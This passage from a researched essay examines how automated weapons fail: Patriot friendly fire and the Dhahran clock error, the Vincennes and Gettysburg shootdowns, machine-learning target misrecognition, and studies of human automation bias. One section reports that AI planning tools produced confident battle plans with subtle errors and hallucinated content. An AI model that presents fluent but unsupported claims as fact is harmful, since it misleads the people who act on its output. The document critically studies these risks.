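Riggs adds that the crew could have pressed a button to see whether the object was moving as slowly as an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. White's lead pilot was not shot down, although his F-18 also began to appear as a ballistic missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles further south. Its officers had more time and, despite orders to launch, waited to examine the flight data. The next day the first battery's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and its commanders held their fire because they no longer trusted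 the system. Riggs had left the battery by then and relied on unnamed sources for these events. Nobody can check them against a full electronic record, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

### What the Patriot inquiries found

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army apparently did not follow the recommendation, as The Aviationist reports that nobody was disciplined. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F-18.

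The most important review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. It judged Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But the committee identified three shortfalls behind the friendly fire.

The first problem was that Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The committee was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. The second was that air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the real war involved a handful of enemy missiles among tens of thousands of friendly flights. The committee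 recommended giving operators more control.

It also counted a third friendly-fire incident. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot, believing the battery was the enemy's, fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. Ding reports that aircrews dreaded flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often.

The Army had reason to expect these failures. CBS News quotes a 1996 Pentagon report that Patriot had "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, meaning that in tests it often tried to shoot down friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers did not fully fix the misclassifications and that crew training never included warnings about them. The Army's inquiry described Patriot as "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According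 to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had already acknowledged in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air.

After Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This stopped the accidents but also largely removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a distant headquarters can approve a shot. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

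### The clock error at Dhahran

Patriot had failed in the opposite way twelve years earlier. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile, hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that was supposed to protect the area never fired. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the way the computer handled time.

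When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it will be a moment later and searches only that area, called the "range gate". If the computer finds an object there, it confirms that the object is a Scud and continues tracking it. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the computer loses the missile.

The prediction depends on the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100..., which goes on for ever, as a third does in decimal. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a 1992 analysis by the computer scientist Skeel, calculates that the stored value was too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰).

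The battery had been running for about 100 hours without a restart, long enough for the error to build up:

- Error in each tenth of a second: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
- Tenths of a second in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total error: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds
- Distance a Scud covers in that time at 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second): 0.343 × 1,676 ≈ 575 metres

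The GAO's table gives a shift of 687 metres after 100 hours, which implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Its text gives a lower speed of 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,700 metres per second. At either speed, the shift was far too large for the range gate. The GAO reports a shift of 20% after eight hours, which its table puts at 55 metres, so the gate must have been about 275 metres across. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours. After 100 hours, the shift was about 250%.

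Skeel noticed that the clock error should have had little effect, because the computer predicts a missile's position using only the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If both clock readings are wrong by the same proportion, nearly all of the error disappears in the subtraction. For two pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

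The error mattered because programmers had only partly fixed it. When they adapted Patriot for fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they didn't insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The old error would have been harmless if they had left every conversion unchanged. Instead, the computer subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second.

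On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data showing the drift after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February and on 21 February warned users against "very long run times", but it did not specify a limit. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

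The clock error did not necessarily cause the 28 deaths. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all, so a battery with an accurate clock might have fired and missed.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, looking into reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook Iran Air flight 655, an airliner, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

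The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft, helped classify them and matched weapons to targets. According to the Navy's inquiry, which Ding summarises, Aegis supplied accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might.

The Navy and Congress mostly blamed human error under stress. They said the crew expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the data to fit, a tendency psychologists call "scenario fulfillment". Ding puts more weight on the design of the displays. Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To work that out, operators had to compare earlier and later readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an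 indicator that would show this directly. Operators may also have mistaken the aircraft's decreasing distance from the ship for decreasing altitude.

Another possibility is that the crew of the Vincennes read the altitude of the wrong aircraft. Aegis gives each object a track number, and the airliner's was initially 4474. Aegis may have automatically changed it to 4131, the number another American warship was using for the same aircraft, and then given 4474 to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier far away in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked about 4474 would then have got the altitude of the jet, which really was descending. Aegis had no alert to tell the crew about the change.

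If this reconstruction is right, it weakens the finding that the data was accurate, because the altitude was correct for 4474 but that number no longer referred to the airliner. But it doesn't rule out the psychological explanation, since a frightened crew would be less likely to question a reading that matched their fears.

Testing had done little to reveal such problems. A General Accounting Office report, based on interviews from before the accident, found that crews in Aegis trials could often guess the direction, timing and type of a mock attack. The Navy's 153-page report on the shootdown refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

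### USS Gettysburg

Aegis was also involved in an incident in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg was guarding the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drone and cruise missile attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement. The Gettysburg's crew mistook a Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet coming in to land on the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. Both airmen saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The ship then fired at a second Super Hornet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

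The Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had missed the planning for that day's air strikes. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shooting because its helicopter was landing. The data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft kept dropping out. Some calls to cease fire were not heard or were ignored.

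IFF failed again, this time on the ship. The equipment had broken down repeatedly during the voyage, but the sailors on duty did not know that it wasn't working that night. Navy officials later told reporters that the fault lay partly in software and affected other warships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting problems with Aegis.

The investigation still held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". Public accounts don't establish whether Aegis labelled the jets as missiles or the crew did so from incomplete data. The automated equipment clearly failed to identify friendly aircraft, but it may not have chosen the wrong targets.

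### A gun and a torpedo

In October 2007, an automated anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African army exercise at Lohatla and killed nine soldiers. Early reports suggested a software fault, but the official explanation was a mechanical failure. If that explanation is right, the accident had little to do with automation and is weak evidence about AI, though people often cite it as a case of a robot turning on its owners.

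In October 1944, the submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a Japanese ship near Taiwan. The torpedo veered off course, ran in a circle and sank the Tang, killing 78 of its crew. The torpedo could not recognise a target and was supposed only to hold a course. The captain saw it coming back and tried to get out of the way, but he could not stop it. An operator also cannot stop a drone that has no radio link once it has been launched.

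### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, somebody knew about the problem in advance. Exercises had exposed the weakness of Mode 4, soldiers had watched false missiles cross their screens, Israel had measured the clock drift, and Jaffe had argued about the altitude display. The people who had to decide whether to fire usually didn't have this knowledge, or had it in a form too vague to use. This pattern calls for some caution, though, because armed forces receive many warnings about weapons, and investigators mostly look back at the ones that preceded a disaster.

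Two changes meant to make Patriot work better or more safely helped cause failures. The incomplete clock fix turned a harmless error into a serious one, and the standby rule gave the tactical director an order that sounded like preparation but caused the system to fire. Both changes were reasonable in themselves, but the people who made them, or those who had to use them, had lost track of how the rest of the system would respond.

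The cases differ most in how much of the decision to fire was automated. On the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, people decided to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also decided to fire, but relied on a computer's classification of the aircraft. In the F-18 case, the system fired automatically when the officer in charge thought he was only getting ready. Sorting the accidents into human error and machine error is therefore misleading. Hawley regards the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense, while Ding thinks better software development could have prevented much of what went wrong.

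Dhahran also differs from the others because the weapon failed to fire when it should have. This makes it harder to say what a safer Patriot would have looked like. Stricter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado, but they might also have let a real missile reach the battery.

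## How do weapons that use machine learning fail?

After the failure at Dhahran, engineers could find the faulty time conversions in Patriot's program and correct them. A weapon that uses machine learning has no equivalent line of code to correct, because nobody writes the rule that separates a tank from a tractor. Software derives that rule from examples, and the rule can pass every test its makers set but still fail when the weapon is used somewhere new.

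### How a model learns to recognise a tank

Take an invented drone that searches farmland for tanks and attacks them without asking anyone. Its makers collect photographs, and people draw a box around each vehicle and label it "tank", "truck" or "car". The drone's model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeats a short cycle:

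1. The training software feeds in a few photographs, and the network calculates a score for each label.
2. The software measures how far the scores are from the labels that people gave.
3. It changes every parameter slightly, in whichever direction would have made the error smaller.
4. It moves on to other photographs.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a study led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) ran about 64,800 of these cycles to teach a network to recognise 15 types of military vehicle. They had only 24 training photographs of each type, so they started from a network that already had general training on large image collections.

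Once in the air, the drone locates possible targets in a wide image and then labels each one. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) calls these steps detection and classification. The drone flies past a tank if it fails to detect it, and may attack something that isn't a tank if it assigns the wrong label.

The label comes with a percentage. In a common design, the network gives each label a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares of 100%. Suppose an object scores 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for car:

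- Tank's share = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 94%

A 94% score for "tank" measures how much more the image resembles the training pictures of tanks than those of trucks and cars, not the chance that the object is a tank. The network does not understand the scene, and it has no information that tanks have crews or that a row of parked buses suggests a school.

### Irrelevant cues

The drone's first failure can begin during training. Training strengthens any pattern that helps the model tell the labels apart, even one unrelated to the vehicle. If the makers photographed most of their tanks on a muddy training ground and most of their cars in town, the model learns to treat mud as evidence of a tank.

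Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how well a network could identify vehicles from the background alone. He used radar images of ten military vehicles, a standard test set on which networks now score about 99%. He blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, then trained and tested a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

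That result proves only that the background reveals which vehicle is in the picture. A network that receives the whole picture might still rely on the vehicle itself, but Shaya's second test is stronger evidence that it doesn't. He trained networks on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in two simple landscapes, then tested them on images from a factory area, a town and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Networks that received only the vehicle, with the surroundings blanked out, reached 30.8% in the new places, so the background must have been misleading the networks that received the whole picture.

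More training on radar images didn't fix the problem. A network already trained on about 180,000 of them identified military vehicles from the bare ground with 79.2% accuracy, even better than the first network. The percentages would differ for a camera drone, but the mechanism is the same.

The invented drone passes its factory test easily, because the test photographs come from the same muddy training ground.

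### False statements in the briefing

A drone with a working camera can still fail if it is sent to search the wrong place. Suppose a staff officer asks a language model to summarise the night's intelligence, and the summary places a tank company in an orchard that no report mentions. The officer could then send the drone to a place where there was never anything to attack. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define a hallucination as fluent, grammatical text that is factually wrong or unsupported by the evidence. *ConDABench* (2025) explains that models produce such text because their training rewards fluency and doesn't check truth. For example, a model may report a 15% rise in sales for a year that its data don't cover.

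Public data on how often this happens in real targeting work is hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from US Air Force experiments with planning software, though not all of the software's errors were hallucinations. In one experiment, AI tools wrote ten plans for an air attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to write three. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the AI plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor although the weather was cloudy.

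The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It also mentions a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Two of the vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. If only 70% were valid, a tool that fast would produce about 1,800 invalid ones an hour, far more than any staff could check. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats earlier researchers' advice to use language models in military decisions only as aids to a human operator.

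### Distribution shift

Weapons that use machine learning can fail when the conditions they encounter differ from their training data, a problem called distribution shift. For example, a drone trained on summer photographs of tanks might fly over snow and encounter tanks that are covered by nets or missing a turret. The outlines and textures that raised the "tank" score in training are then missing or look different, so the score is a less reliable sign that a tank is present.

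Camouflage is the best-measured case. Stein and colleagues' detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on ordinary photographs of military vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. The score depends on both labeling each vehicle correctly and drawing an accurate box around it. Branches and leaves lowered the score most. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The types included the Russian T-90, the German Leopard 2 and the American M1A2, and a weapon in Ukraine that confused them could attack friendly forces.

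Stein and colleagues recovered 44% of the drop by using an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto some of the training photographs, which raised the score to 69.9. But this works only for changes the makers anticipate. The head of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Military Times also cited 2024 Pentagon data showing that the accuracy of Maven, the American targeting software, fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

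Networks also make more mistakes when the viewing angle differs from those in their training images, and a drone's viewing angle changes as it dives. When Shaya tested networks on radar images taken 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, they got 57% right on average. At 45 degrees, they got 26% right.

Makers of cheap drones may be tempted to use free models that were not trained for military use. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of public models on new military footage from France and Norway. TNO ran the study with arms makers including Rheinmetall and Kongsberg. The models had to find people and vehicles but not identify their type, and even the best only approached an average precision of 30%.

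Many of these failures are misses, in which the model fails to recognize a target. A miss protects bystanders if the drone then crashes in a field or flies home, but it is more dangerous if the drone keeps searching until the model gives something a high enough score to attack.

### Confident wrong answers

The drone now passes over a combine harvester, which wasn't in its training set. Softmax still has to divide 100% among tank, truck and car. Suppose the harvester resembles none of them and gets raw scores of −1, −4 and −5. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as before, so the answer is again "tank, 94%". An instruction to attack only when the tank score is above 90% wouldn't stop the drone.

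Designers can add a label for "none of these" or score each label separately. This helps, but the network can learn what "none of these" looks like only from the other objects the designers thought to include in the training data.

Adding more pictures of some vehicles can even make networks worse at recognising the rest. In another of Shaya's tests, networks had to recognise vehicles from an angle 45 degrees away from any training image of them. They got 22.4% right when every type had this gap. When only a few types had it, accuracy on those few fell to 9%, and the networks mostly mistook them for the types they had seen from the correct angle. An army is likely to have many good pictures of enemy tanks and few of the local farm machinery or an ally's older vehicles, so its networks could well make the most harmful kind of error, mistaking civilian or allied vehicles for enemy tanks.

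A model is miscalibrated when its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a 2021 example, an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. The program performed well until testers changed the sensor and the viewing angle. After that it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed at 90%. These figures come from a general's remarks about a single test, so they show that such a gap can occur but not how common it is.

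Software that detects when an image is unlike the training set could serve as a safeguard, but it may raise the alarm too often. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports that, at one setting, four versions of a radar-image classifier flagged between 48% and 92% of the same 1,345 images as outliers, though they generally labelled the images correctly. A drone that broke off at every such alarm would abandon many attacks, and its users would probably switch the alarm off.

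The invented drone has no alarm, and it dives on the harvester.

### Updates and learning in the field

If a weapon's model misidentifies harvesters, its makers can add pictures of harvesters to the training data and retrain it. The network uses the same parameters for every task, so a change that fixes one error can cause another elsewhere.

Liezenga and colleagues' experiment shows this on a small scale. They further trained publicly available models on drone footage of Chinese cities to improve recognition from the air. The models got better at this, though they still struggled with small objects, but they got worse at recognition from the ground. The hypothetical drone might likewise learn to leave harvesters alone but become worse at telling tanks from trucks in snow, and nobody would know unless they repeated the snow tests.

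Some systems continue to learn after delivery. In Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the researcher Ayeza Areej argues that a certificate no longer quite describes such a weapon, because its behaviour changes with whatever it encounters in combat. She notes that most AI systems do not learn this way, and that neither the ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar nor the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia is an example. For now, a hurried update between flights is probably the more realistic danger.

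### What is new compared with hand-written software

Earlier weapons had serious faults too, but the RAF board could read Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) explains that a neural network's equivalent of those criteria is spread over tens of millions of parameters, which no person can follow. Engineers can estimate which parts of an image raised a score, but they can't edit the program to narrow its definition of a tank. They can only retrain the model and test it.

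Failures are also harder to predict from tests. Once engineers understood Patriot's clock error, they could calculate how long a battery could safely run, but there is no comparable calculation for how much snow or foliage a recognition model can tolerate. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) raises the problem that an average score may hide whether accuracy declines steadily or collapses once something covers a certain part of the vehicle. Tiny alterations to an image can also change a network's answer, which an enemy can exploit.

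Drones that run copies of the same model also share its flaws, so they can fail together. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones at a time, and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, about ten drones go wrong in each raid, usually between four and 16. If all the errors come from one flaw that appears in one raid out of 100, then 99 raids go perfectly and all 1,000 drones go wrong in the other. The average error rate is the same, but in the second case an army could fly dozens of perfect raids and conclude that its drones were safe. Real fleets would fall somewhere between the two, because even identical drones meet different scenes, but many would meet similar ones, such as fields with harvesters in the harvest season.

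Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) overstates the difference between this kind of common-cause failure and the loss of the Tornado, which it attributes to the identification system of a single battery. Other Patriot batteries presumably used the same broad criteria, and the clock error was also in the software, not in one faulty machine. Copying the same flaw across many weapons is an old problem, but cheap drones greatly increase the number of copies, and often have no crew on the spot whose behaviour might vary between units.

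### Swarms

Systems that each work properly can still fail together. Suppose ten drones follow a rule that no two may attack the same vehicle, to avoid waste. If there are only six tanks in the area, the rule pushes the other four drones towards the next-best matches, which may be farm vehicles. A confidence threshold should make them hold off, but it may not help, as the harvester's 94% confidence score showed.

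Weapons that share information can also become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose three drones each give an object a 70% chance of being a tank, and the swarm's software combines their reports as if they were independent. If the odds start even, each report multiplies them by 7/3, so three reports raise them to 12.7 to 1, or 93%, and the swarm attacks. But if all three drones run the same model and view the object from the same side, the second and third reports add almost nothing, and the true probability is still close to 70%. A second battery's report misled the Patriot crews in much the same way before the loss of the F-18.

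Testing the recogniser, the sharing software and the attack rule separately would reveal neither problem. More generally, Kelsey Atherton writes in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* that communication, identification and fire control can each fail at a different point, and that the combined effects of these failures are hard to predict.

### Do models make fewer mistakes than people?

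People make terrible mistakes with weapons too, and they get tired and frightened, which a model doesn't. Labelling drone footage is dull work, and fatigue leads to errors, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. On the Vincennes, fear may have affected how the crew read their instruments. An uncrewed weapon can also wait or move closer before it attacks, even at the risk of being shot down, because it has no crew to protect. Atherton credits this last point to the defence analyst Larry Lewis.

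Models sometimes find what people miss. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that an early version of the system picked out someone hiding in bushes during an American raid, whom none of the human screeners had seen. *Point, click, destroy*, another account of the book, describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to fire. Maven later found him faster in the same video, so a good recognition model could save a life in that situation.

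The most favourable figures come from an Air Force planning experiment in late 2025. Henley's Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that 97% of the plans from the best AI tools were viable, against 48% of those from people, and that the tools took under a minute where people took about 19. The organisers also saw no hallucinations, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a stark contrast to the subtle errors in earlier tests. The result is striking, though it compares the best of the software with typical human performance. But the exercise was a simulation in which people added weather effects by hand, and the software had to write plans, not decide whether an object in front of a camera was a tank.

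Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to Pentagon figures cited by Military Times. These data are at least two years old, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap. Accuracy claims for Maven also vary widely. Trajectory Magazine repeats a figure of about 80% from Maven's first week of combat trials in 2017, while Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true if the first figure is the share of real objects that the software found and the second is the share of its alerts that were false, which matters more for bystanders.

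A test that settled whether a weapon's software does worse than people would give the same images and the same few seconds to decide to people, the software, and people working with the software. The images would show camouflaged and wrecked vehicles, civilians, and objects missing from the training set, in places where nobody had collected training images. Testers would count attacks on the wrong object separately from missed targets, because a single accuracy figure mixes the two. The Maven figures seem to be the closest that anyone has published to such a test, and they cover only naming objects in images. Manufacturers and armed forces may have privately run such tests on actual weapons. The public figures so far don't support a Maven team member's claim to Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

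## Can a human supervisor catch the errors?

A human supervisor can catch some of a weapon's errors but may miss others. Experiments show that people sometimes follow wrong advice from software and sometimes reject correct advice. A supervisor's success also depends heavily on the staffing, training and equipment that armed forces provide.

### What a supervisor needs

Suppose the invented drone from the previous section sends an officer its picture of the combine harvester, labeled "tank, 94%", and waits for approval before it dives. To prevent the attack, the officer needs time to look, information that doesn't come from the same software, some knowledge of how the software fails, the authority to refuse, and a working way to stop the drone. Any of these can be missing even when the officer is formally in the loop.

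If the officer sees only a small image and the label, he has little evidence for checking the software's answer. A view from another angle or a report from a nearby patrol would help much more. He may also never learn what the software has left out. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a worse case, in which the software narrows the options before the commander realises there was a choice.

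An officer who knows that the training data contained no harvesters will check more carefully before approving a target in a wheat field in August. Without such knowledge, his approval does little to prevent errors. Hawley, the psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system", according to Breaking Defense.

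Even a trained supervisor has trouble staying alert when nothing happens for hours. After the Patriot shootdowns, an American general described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Breaking Defense compares this problem with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The airspeed sensors froze, the autopilot switched itself off, and the surprised crew had to take over. One pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

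An officer may have the right on paper to refuse any strike but know that his commander judges him by the number he approves. War on the Rocks argues that whether armed forces treat judgment as a duty or a delay depends on their doctrine, their command climate and how they evaluate their people. The US directive on autonomous weapons offers little help because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, it doesn't cover decision-support systems.

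Finally, the supervisor needs a working way to stop the weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link won't receive an order to abort. The supervisor also has to understand the controls, unlike the Patriot director who ordered his launchers to "ready" and set off a launch.

### A time budget

Suppose that software proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes. One supervisor can properly check 12 targets an hour and leave the other 48 unchecked, or spend one minute on each of the 60, a fifth of the time needed. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, the software produces six wrong targets an hour. A supervisor who picks 12 at random and checks them perfectly will catch an average of 1.2 of those six.

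A high number of targets doesn't prove that nobody checked them. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece that calls for binding rules on these weapons, reports that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 42 an hour. If each check took five minutes, the checks would take 83 hours of work a day, or about ten people on eight-hour shifts, which a large military headquarters could easily provide. The piece also cites a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in one hour, which would need more than 80 people checking at once. But five minutes is only an assumption, and a check that required a new surveillance flight could take hours.

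Extra staff can't help when a decision must be made in seconds. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose crew have set its Aegis system to ask permission before firing. When the alarm sounds, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and the ship is lost. The story is fictional, but requiring approval can also kill people in a real attack. A fighter pilot with armed drone escorts, usually called loyal wingmen, could face the opposite danger. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot in combat might overlook a civilian aircraft on a target list from the drones' software.

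### Do people follow wrong advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it, using 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's and practised five times. They then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most of these answers, they received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random.

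People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The pattern is plausible, but the 16% figure is probably based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

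The experiment also measured how often people changed their answers, which doesn't show how often the advice misled them. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than a coin toss, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. The paper's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians when the AI was wrong.

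Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study can't establish this because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, when AI tools were much less familiar.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people often deferred to a robot whose advice was random. In the experiments, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to identify it from memory as enemy or civilian, hear the robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their first answers were right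 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online, but accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3% after the robot disagreed.

The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. But the West Point cadets could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for 0.65 seconds. People seem to defer most when they can't check the answer themselves, and an officer who receives little more than a label can't check it either.

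*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from Britain's defence laboratory, reports an experiment in which 295 people online tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those given AI advice followed it on 30.5 of 40 faces when it was right and on 17.9 of 40 when it was wrong. People without advice classify about 67% of such faces correctly, so they would get about 13 of 40 wrong. Wrong advice therefore added an estimated five errors per 40 faces, and right advice prevented about four. Advice that supposedly came from people had almost the same effect, so the problem may have less to do with AI than with advice in general.

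More accurate software can also make its supervisors worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose that software errs in 10% of cases and an alert supervisor catches 80% of the errors, so that wrong attacks occur in 2% of cases. If an upgrade cuts the software's error rate to 2%, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, wrong attacks still occur in 1.6% of cases. The upgrade reduces software errors by 80% but wrong attacks by only 20%.

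### Rejecting correct advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject software's advice despite good reason to follow it. A 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues found aversion more common than over-reliance across many kinds of work, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026).

The most realistic military evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky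 writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, though he calls it a single study with clear limitations.

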